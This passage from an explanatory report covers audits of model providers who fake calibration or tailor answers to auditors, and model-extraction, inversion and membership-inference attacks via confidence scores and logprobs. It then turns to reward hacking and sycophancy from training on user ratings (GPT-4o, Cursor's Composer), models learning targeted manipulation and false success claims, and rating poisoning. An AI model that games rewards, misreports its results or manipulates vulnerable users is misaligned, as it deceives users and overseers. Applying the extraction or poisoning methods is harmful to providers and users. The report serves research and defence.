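In the standard version of Confidential Guardian, the auditor provides the reference data. Rabanser and colleagues also allow the provider to supply its own hidden data, which takes fewer resources but requires the auditor to trust that the data are representative. That may suit a hospital checking its own quality, but it would not suit an investigation of a lender suspected of cheating, since the lender could leave out the people it had targeted.

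Even an auditor's own data offer little protection if the provider sees them before training the model. Luck and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Confidential Guardian, studied cryptographic audits of accuracy, fairness and privacy. They showed that a provider who knows the audit records can construct training data so that an honestly trained model gives the right answers on those records but behaves differently elsewhere. In one attack, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. Most of their tests used decision trees, and their results for neural networks are preliminary. They examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

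Luck and colleagues did not examine Confidential Guardian, but the weakness they describe could also affect a calibration test. A lender that knew the reference cases in advance might train its model to give accurate scores on them and low scores to similar applicants. To prevent this kind of cheating, they propose that the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh data, and produce the proof only after that. Because an audit usually reveals its data, the auditor needs a new set each time. Luck and colleagues calculate that 10,000 fresh records would be enough to certify that a model's error rate is no more than 4 percentage points above the permitted limit, with at most a 0.1% chance of passing a worse model.

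Where proofs require too many resources, an auditor may have to rely on answers that the provider could falsify. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that in an audit of 400 people divided equally between two groups, a provider can hide one percentage point of excess disparity in approval rates by changing only two answers.

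The proposed solution is to make the provider produce answers for a much larger set of people. The auditor then collects only the answers it needs, using private information retrieval, which prevents the provider from learning which answers were collected. To be confident of passing, the provider has to falsify many more answers, so the auditor is more likely to catch it by comparing some of them with answers it already knows. This takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof of every score, but it only makes cheating easier to detect, whereas the proof prevents the provider from inventing scores.

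The concern about tailored answers has some basis in practice. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

### When the data miss the targeted group

A calibration test can only find faults among the people its reference data covers. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from the reference data, Mirage became harder to detect on every dataset. Slight underconfidence remained even after they removed the whole group, probably because the training had also lowered the scores of similar cases just outside the targeted region. Underconfidence that slight would be weak evidence for accusing a lender.

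The auditor does not know whom the lender has targeted. The group in the loan experiment was defined by age, credit score and loan purpose, and a random sample of 1,000 applicants would contain only about 22 of its members. Testing calibration separately within groups would make the evidence clearer. In the 60% bin example, the gap is 35 points for the 20 targeted applicants alone, compared with 12 for the whole bin. But the auditor would have to guess the right combination of features, and small groups can show large gaps by chance.

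### Honest and deliberate underconfidence

Failing the test does not prove bad intent. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the provider has already calibrated its model, and they acknowledge that miscalibration can have innocent causes, so they treat a failure as a reason to investigate. Adversarial training, for instance, can leave a model underconfident even though its developers only meant to protect it. The researchers do not measure how often models from honest providers fail the bin-by-bin test, which an auditor would need to know before choosing a tolerance. An investigator would probably need other evidence to establish intent, such as training code or earlier versions of the model.

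A lender could pass a calibration test and still treat applicants unfairly. If it collected less information about one group, its model might become less accurate and less confident about that group. Its scores would then be calibrated, and the lender could refer as many of those applicants as before. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an owner could also create uncertainty by corrupting the training data, but they expect this to be harder to control and to reduce accuracy somewhat. That lower accuracy could help the model pass the test.

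The same thing can happen without deception. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) that people from groups with a history of exclusion from lending often have thinner credit records, so a model may have good reason to be less sure about them. A single threshold then sends more of them to manual review, where they wait longer and depend more on the judgement of individual loan officers. Sargeant and colleagues argue that UK courts could recognise this as a disadvantage under the Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. If they are right, an applicant might be able to bring a claim without showing that the lender faked uncertainty.

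Sargeant and colleagues prefer a system that always shows the prediction to the loan officer and adds a warning when the model is unsure. This would also make Mirage less useful, because the officer would see that the model expected a targeted applicant to repay. They argue for the warning on legal grounds but leave open whether it improves decisions, since people often struggle to interpret information about uncertainty.

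## What published confidence scores reveal about a model and its training data

If a lender's model returns a probability to five decimal places along with "approve" or "refuse", each query has about 100,000 possible answers instead of two, and the answer depends on the model's exact weights. An outsider can use this extra detail to copy the model, reconstruct some of its training data, or work out whether a particular person's record was in that data.

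### Solving for a model's weights

The simplest model to copy is a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions such as whether a borrower will repay. The model multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant β, and converts the total to a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + β))

Rearranging the formula undoes the conversion:

w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + β = ln(p / (1 − p))

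Someone who chose the inputs and can see p knows everything in this equation except the d weights and the constant. Each exact probability therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 independent queries are enough to find them all.

Suppose the lender's model uses only income and debt, both measured relative to the average applicant. For an average applicant it returns 73.11%, so the total is ln(0.7311/0.2689) = 1, which is also β. One extra unit of income raises the probability to 88.08% and the total to 2, so the weight on income is 1. One extra unit of debt instead gives 62.25% and a total of 0.5, so the weight on debt is −0.5. After these three queries, the outsider can calculate the lender's score for any applicant. Three approvals without probabilities would have shown only that each total was above the lender's cut-off.

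Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested model copying on commercial services that trained models on customers' data and answered queries from other software through an API. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence scores. The researchers attacked only models they had trained themselves. In local tests, two-category logistic regressions took an average of 41 queries to copy, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. On Amazon's service, copying a model that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and 15 cents, including the queries needed to work out how Amazon had converted the inputs.

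A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, and its confidence score often differs from one endpoint to another. The researchers had no such equation to solve for a tree, but they could use the score to tell which path an input had taken. On BigML, they recovered every path of a credit-risk tree with 1,150 queries.

The cost of copying a logistic regression depends on the number of unknowns, regardless of how much the owner spent on training data. A customer who needs many predictions could save money by copying the model first. A fraudster could test false applications on a copy of a lender's model until one passed, and the lender would see only the successful one.

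### Reconstructing faces and survey answers

Model inversion works backwards from a model's output to the data behind it. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart trained three face-recognition models on photographs of 40 people for *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. Given only a name, their attack started with a blank image and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the model's confidence that the image showed that person. Without confidence scores, most small adjustments would not have changed the output, so the attack would have had little to guide it.

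The researchers then paid online workers to match each reconstructed face to one of five photographs, or say that the person was not among them. For the simplest model, the workers were right 75% of the time overall and identified up to 87% of the people whose photographs were shown. Random guessing would have been right less than 20% of the time. The two more complex networks produced blurrier faces. An attacker who could only send queries would have needed about a minute per face for the simplest model, but 50 to 80 days for either of the others.

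Inversion takes fewer queries if the attacker copies the model first. Tramèr and colleagues copied a similar face-recognition model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy. They estimated that inverting the original through its API would have taken about 800,000 queries.

These models had a separate category for each person, so an image that scored highly in a category tended to resemble a real person. A category such as "will repay" covers many borrowers, so a search for its most typical input would probably produce a composite. The early results were also limited to simple models. Jia's *The Secret Revealer* describes previous attempts to invert neural networks as unconvincing and presents a method that inverts deep networks with high success rates.

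Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked a decision tree built from a survey about steak and risk-taking, which asked whether people had ever cheated on a partner. BigML's published version included the number of respondents on each path, so anyone could calculate the tree's confidence. An attacker who knew a respondent's other answers could use these counts to identify 21% of those who had admitted cheating, with no false identifications. A query-only attack, which did not use the counts, found the same share, but 14% of its identifications were wrong. On a larger survey about marriage and pornography, 61% of the query-only attack's identifications were wrong.

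### Detecting who was in the training data

Membership inference is a way to judge whether a particular record was in a model's training data, based on the model's higher confidence on records it was trained on. Shokri and colleagues demonstrated it in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) on models trained with Google's and Amazon's machine learning services.

In the attack described by Shokri and colleagues, the attacker first trains several "shadow" models that imitate the target. The attacker chooses their training data, and so knows which records each was trained on. The attacker then trains another model to distinguish the scores for those records from the scores for other records, and applies it to the target's scores to infer which records were in the target's training data. Shokri and colleagues showed that the shadow models could be trained on synthetic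 data generated by querying the target, so the attacker needed no prior knowledge of the real data's distribution.

A simpler attack by Yeom and colleagues classifies a record as training data if the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that this attack was nearly as accurate as one that uses a neural network trained on shadow models.

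An attack can be accurate in such tests and still be poor at picking patients out of a crowd. Suppose a hospital's model is more than 99% confident about 70% of the patients in its training data and 30% of other people. An attacker who guesses that everyone above 99% was in the data would be right 70% of the time in a test with equal numbers of each group. But in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in the data, the attacker would flag 70 patients and 2,970 others. The attack is more dangerous to someone the attacker already suspects was a patient.

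### Stealing the last layer of a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits to probabilities. Some APIs return logprobs, the logarithms of the highest probabilities.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that these numbers expose part of the model itself. The last layer turns h internal numbers into logits for l tokens:

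z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of h internal numbers, W is a table of weights with l rows and h columns, and z is the list of logits. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while a model's width, h, is typically a few thousand.

If h were 2, every list of logits would be a combination of the same two columns of W. Anyone who had two independent lists could write every other list as a combination of them. For any h, as an attacker collects lists from more prompts, the number of independent lists stops growing at h. On an open model whose width h is known to be 2,048, this method gave 2,047. The same calculation recovers W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

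No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned every logit. OpenAI's returned logprobs for only the top five tokens, but it let users add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. A large enough bias could move unlikely tokens into the top five. Because the attacker knew the size of the bias, they could subtract its effect and build up the full list of logits a few tokens at a time.

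| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the tests, confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time and published an estimated width of 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo. They estimated the cost at under $1,000.

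A model's width gives some indication of its overall size, which companies often keep secret. The last layer can't produce text by itself, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to others. Their attack recovers far less of a model than the 2016 attacks on logistic regressions, which could copy the whole model.

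OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. One defence Carlini and colleagues proposed is to refuse any request that both uses a bias and asks for logprobs. They calculated that this would make the attack about ten times as expensive. It would not stop the attack, because an attacker can still measure how much bias a token needs before the model chooses it. Their best attack of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when logprobs were available. Removing the bias option would block both versions, but some developers use it to control what a model writes.

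*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) explains that outsiders could still recover hidden probabilities from OpenAI's API. The API let users bias tokens and see the top token's log probability, which was enough to work out the probability of any chosen token through repeated queries. The paper's attack uses these probabilities to infer a hidden prompt, such as the private instructions a company adds before a customer's text.

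### What providers expose in 2025 and 2026

Many providers still return confidence scores. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 language models, returned between 5 and 20 log probabilities (logprobs) per token. These included all of xAI's available models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many models whose weights are public. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) found that 8 of 14 major vendors returned such scores and another 5 had built the function but not made it available. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 tokens as the usual maximum.

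Published accounts conflict on whether Google's Gemini exposes token probabilities. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) lists it among the models that do, but *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that it did not. They may describe different versions or services.

The attack on logistic regression depends only on algebra, so it still works wherever a service returns precise probabilities from such a model and lets users choose the inputs freely. Outsiders don't need to steal the last layer of a language model whose weights are already public. But companies often train these models further on private data, and an API that returns scores may then expose that data.

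Probabilities can also reveal text that a language model has memorised. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a passage gives the chance that the model will reproduce the passage exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example where this chance was 14%, although the model's most likely continuation did not match the training text. Hiding the probabilities would make such a passage harder to find but would not keep it secret, because at 14% per attempt, someone who asked 20 times would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

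### Rounding or withholding scores

Rounding the scores is the mildest defence, and its effect depends on the attack. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded scores to the nearest 0.05, their query-only attack no longer produced a recognisable face, but they did not test an attack designed to cope with rounding. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack for copying logistic regressions with several categories. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one using labels alone. In the two-input example, rounding to whole percentages gives weights of 1.00 and −0.51, close to the true 1 and −0.5. Even rounding to the nearest 5% gives rough estimates of 1.10 and −0.69.

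Rounding that coarse would harm honest users. Suppose a bank buys its scores from another company and sends every application below 95% confidence to staff. If the company rounds to the nearest 5%, scores from 92.5% to 97.5% all appear as 95%. The bank can no longer tell which of these applications it should decide automatically.

Withholding scores altogether makes copying slower. Tramèr and colleagues compared attacks that used scores with attacks that saw only the predicted category:

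| Model | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two categories | 41 (exact copy) | 827 (over 99% agreement) |
| Logistic regression, several categories | 260 (exact copy) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (about 99%) |

The label-only attacks concentrate on inputs near the boundary between categories, where a small change alters the answer. Choosing inputs this way gave little benefit for neural networks. An attack that takes 108,200 queries might save a thief nothing compared with paying for predictions, but someone trying to evade a fraud detector might accept the cost.

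A provider could also limit the number of queries, but a limit would do little to protect a model that an outsider can copy with 41 queries. Carlini and colleagues' attacks needed up to millions of queries even for the smallest OpenAI model. That many would be easier to notice, but an attacker could divide them among many accounts.

Training with differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a model, which can make it harder to infer whether that record was in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it does not necessarily prevent someone from copying the model. For example, a logistic regression with every weight set to zero reveals nothing about its training data, but an outsider can still recover its weights with d + 1 queries.

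When a provider withholds logprobs (the log probabilities of tokens), users lose a useful measure of reliability. They can still ask the model to state its confidence, but *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* cites a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues in which token probabilities were more accurate than stated percentages on health questions, especially for smaller models.

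When a provider withholds logprobs, customers also lose a cheap way to check whether a model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send a single letter to an API, record the logprobs for one token of the reply and test whether the average values change over time. In tests on small open models, this method detected changes as small as one training step. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the cheaper of two existing methods. Customers could use it to detect whether a provider had replaced a model after an audit.

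Security researchers can also use raw scores (logits) to look for poisoning. The method in *GPT, But Backwards* used a small model's logits to find some of the hidden phrases that earlier researchers had planted through training to trigger harmful output.

One compromise is to give different people different levels of detail. A lender that runs its own model can show exact scores to its loan officers and only a decision to applicants. Applicants and regulators then cannot check whether the lender has manipulated the hidden scores, unless it also uses a method such as Confidential Guardian to prove that the scores are calibrated.

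## Products trained on their users' reactions: GPT-4o and Cursor's Composer

Some companies train their models on users' ratings, clicks and other reactions. Users then supply part of the reward signal, and the model can change in ways that neither they nor the developers intended.

### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft's research and Bing teams released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within 24 hours, users had got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in a blog post on 25 March (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). He wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate "malicious intent" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back online during a test, and it posted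 about drugs (Wikipedia, *Tay (chatbot)*).

People often cite Tay as a model that hostile users retrained. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning", and Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes a bot that used people's replies to refine its conversational model. Microsoft encouraged this view by promising on Tay's website that the bot would get smarter, and its conversation more personal, the more people chatted with it. But neither that promise nor Lee's apology explains how the bot learned or whether its weights changed.

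A chatbot can produce offensive text without any change to its weights, for example by repeating a user's words, following the tone of the conversation or retrieving phrases it stored earlier. Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users can make a public chatbot embarrass its owner within a day, but weak evidence about what happens when a company trains on users' reactions. Two later cases, GPT-4o and Cursor's Composer, are much better documented.

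### How ratings entered GPT-4o's training

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

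OpenAI trains each update in two stages. The model first imitates examples of good answers. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In the simplest arrangement, the total is a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

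where each r is one signal's score and each w is its weight. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Suppose a user asks for comments on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on the ratings signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of 20% and the primary reward has the rest, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58. The flattering answer scores higher once the weight of ratings exceeds about 43%, and at 50% it leads 0.70 to 0.65. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but it believes the update's changes together had a similar effect, weakening the primary reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

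OpenAI blamed ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that staff who examined the update found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

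### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI checked the update with offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, and with an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Both looked good, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's written principles for the model discouraged sycophancy, but its release checks included no test for it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

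The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI says it compares results such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too.

The way OpenAI chose the update may have added to the problem. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, narrowed them to a handful that did well on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and came back to it most often. Choosing the most popular of several versions favours flattery even if none of them was trained on ratings.

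The two accounts differ on how clearly staff saw the danger. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and created an internal channel to discuss sycophancy, according to three employees. In both accounts, managers gave more weight to favourable user data than to a warning from staff. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

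| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| 25 April | The release is complete |
| 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and, late that night, changes its standing instructions to limit the damage |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

The rollback restored a version from late March, called GG, which was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG rather than return to an older version because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

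OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, block future releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought a full solution would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models. Commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal OpenAI memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

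### Cursor Tab and the value of saying nothing

Cursor makes a code editor with its own AI models. It first trained on live reactions with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company has a great deal of data on what people accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example:

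- an accepted suggestion earns 0.75
- a rejected suggestion earns −0.25
- showing nothing earns 0

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets −0.15. Training therefore pushes the model to make no suggestion when acceptance is unlikely. This is a form of selective prediction with the threshold built into the model's weights. GitHub Copilot, an older rival, instead used a separate filter to hide suggestions with a score below 15%.

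To adjust the weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient, a method that makes rewarded actions more likely:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in situation s, R is the reward, and J is the average reward. The formula gives the direction in which to change the weights. This change makes actions with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely, in proportion to the size of the reward.

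The average E has to come from actions that the current model took, so after each update Cursor must release the new checkpoint to collect new data. For Tab, this took between an hour and a half and two hours. The method therefore requires frequent releases, which leave little time to review each version.

Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the benefit came from showing programmers fewer suggestions they would have rejected.

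### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer does larger jobs than Tab. Given a request, it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains it on live use:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. One cycle collects billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor converts these responses into rewards.
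3. It calculates a change to all of the model's weights and applies it.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to look for significant losses in performance.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new checkpoint.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of data to make progress.

The tests in step 4 include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) by Cursor's research team, CursorBench's tasks involve a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and their instructions are shorter and vaguer. CursorBench measures code quality and efficiency as well as whether the code works. Unlike OpenAI's A/B test, it does not depend on users' approval, but it can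 only catch problems that its tasks cover.

For Composer 1.5, Cursor published the results of an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures itself and gives no sample size, test length or margin of error. It does not say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. Waiting time is easy to interpret, but an edit that stays in the code may still be wrong. An anonymous commenter on the technology forum Hacker News pointed out that a programmer may accept a suggestion because fixing it would take more effort.

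### Two faults in Composer's rewards

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. Cursor has described two examples from Composer's live training, and neither involved a hostile user.

One problem in Composer's training involved tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid request. Composer began to send broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a genuine attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, while a broken request counts as zero.

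Cursor describes the broken requests as deliberate, but training can produce them without any intention on the model's part. Each failed attempt makes valid requests less likely on similar tasks, so other outputs, including broken requests, become more likely. Tab's reward has the same structure, with zero for showing nothing, but there Cursor wanted the model to hold back. Cursor fixed Composer by counting broken requests as negative examples, but does not say how it discovered the fault.

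The other fault was that Composer could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking the user a clarifying question and writing nothing, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. An assistant should sometimes ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made further questions a disadvantage. Without a change, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to keep the share stable. The company has not published the new function, which would have to discourage needless questions without discouraging useful ones.

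### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Cursor acknowledges that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, since every step from data collection to scoring may contain a loophole. But it argues that the cheating is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and will object, so each attempted hack reveals a problem to fix, something like a bug report.

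The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition Cursor itself states. GPT-4o's reward did not meet that condition. Users gave the faulty model good ratings, preferred its answers and came back more often. People exposed the fault within days by complaining publicly, but the ratings that fed the reward were favorable, so a company that watched only its reward would have seen an improvement.

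In Cursor's own examples, too, the company caught problems largely through monitoring. It found the excess of clarifying questions by tracking how often the model edited code. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how a later version of Composer, in training on simulated tasks, bypassed one task by using a leftover cache file to work out the signature of a deleted function (its name, inputs and output). The company caught this with automated monitoring tools, with no users involved.

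Programmers are still better placed to judge a model's answers than people asking for personal advice, because code that fails to run produces an error message, whereas flattery about a business plan may take months to disprove. But Jackson and colleagues write that Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A security hole that nobody notices for six weeks would not show up in that feedback, and the edit would count as a success. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as its models take on longer tasks and users judge complete results.

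### Manipulation learned from simulated users

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because so many people received it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that training on ratings can also make a model behave harmfully towards a small group of users while answering everyone else normally.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, and had other models play the users and rate its answers. They then trained it repeatedly on the answers that received especially good or bad ratings. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. In therapy conversations, for example, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take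 drugs or commit violence, because those simulated users rated encouragement highly.

In the booking conversations, the tool always failed, but the user could not see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded because users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error. A programmer who relies on an assistant's report that the code works, without checking it, is in a similar position to these users.

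The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave the other users appropriate advice.

This could easily look like progress in an A/B test. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users approve of 80% of answers before and after an update, while the approval rate of the other 20 rises from 40% to 95% because the model now tells them what they want to hear. Overall approval would rise from 79.2% to 80.3%. In the experiment, standard tests also did not reveal the problem when 2% of users were gameable, since the trained model's sycophancy and toxicity scores were no different from the original's.

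Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even as much as 75% of it, had little effect on the model's behaviour in therapy conversations but improved its test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, this stopped the false claims of success but led the model to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

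The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable guide. It usually justified harmful answers as being good for the user.

These experiments used simulated users. The researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic, especially in the advice setting, where users who chose a harmful action always had a good experience. The text the model saw also described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent, although the result held without those labels. The researchers repeated the main finding with models of up to 27 billion weights, still far smaller than the largest commercial systems. The experiments show that ratings can teach a model targeted manipulation, but they do not measure how often it happens in real products.

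Some companies use ratings more cautiously. The main reward for Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger comes from trained annotators who compare answers, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). Meta also built models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up, but ended up using those predictions only to select training examples. Nie and colleagues call user signals noisy and describe their use in reinforcement learning as an open research question. Williams and colleagues argue that annotators are harder to manipulate individually because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

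The developers of a system that writes phone notifications for videos put off using reinforcement learning on clicks for a similar reason. *PushGen* (2025) explains that people click more on notifications containing celebrities' names or specific numbers. Training on clicks could exaggerate this preference until the model invented such details.

### What the companies do not say about dishonest feedback

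Neither OpenAI's nor Cursor's account of these cases considers people who might rate answers dishonestly to change a model. OpenAI treats the thumbs-up signal as a sincere but biased record of what people like. The safety tests it describes focus mainly on malicious users seeking harmful answers, which is a different threat from users trying to influence training. Cursor discusses how its model can exploit the reward, but not how a customer or competitor could.

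Neither company has said how much one account can contribute to an update, whether it removes suspicious ratings, or whether it checks for groups of accounts acting together. Large batches should dilute any one person's effect on Composer, but Cursor hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to estimate how much. Another commenter on Hacker News asked whether a small share of users could get Composer to recommend a malicious software library by consistently choosing it. Williams and colleagues list such deliberate poisoning among the reasons user feedback can be unreliable.

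Later statements from Cursor add little on this point. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with the model's work and updates the model every few hours. He declined to describe the reward signal, but said that live training can only refine a model that is already good, because people would stop using a bad one and provide no feedback. Cursor's May 2026 post on Composer 2.5 again covers reward hacking by the model but not manipulation by users. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor that August, and Cursor's announcement (2026) is about computing power and future products.

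The companies may have defences that they have not disclosed. They have a good reason to keep abuse detection private, since attackers could learn from a published rule what to avoid. Keeping the reward secret has a similar benefit. But this secrecy leaves customers unable to judge how easily other users could influence the model they rely on. Customers also may not know which version they are using, since a new checkpoint is released every few hours.

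## How one user's ratings can change a model for everyone

OpenAI and Cursor have not said how much one account can influence an update, but researchers have tested this on small models. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user, who can write prompts and rate the answers but cannot edit them or reach the training data. In the main experiment, 200 hostile examples were enough to make a model favour false statements about an invented animal called a wag.

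Hillel and colleagues list several reasons companies have regarded ratings as low-risk. Many honest users should outweigh a dishonest one, training on preferences is supposed to affect tone more than facts, and users can only rate what the model writes.

### Why a rating can change a fact

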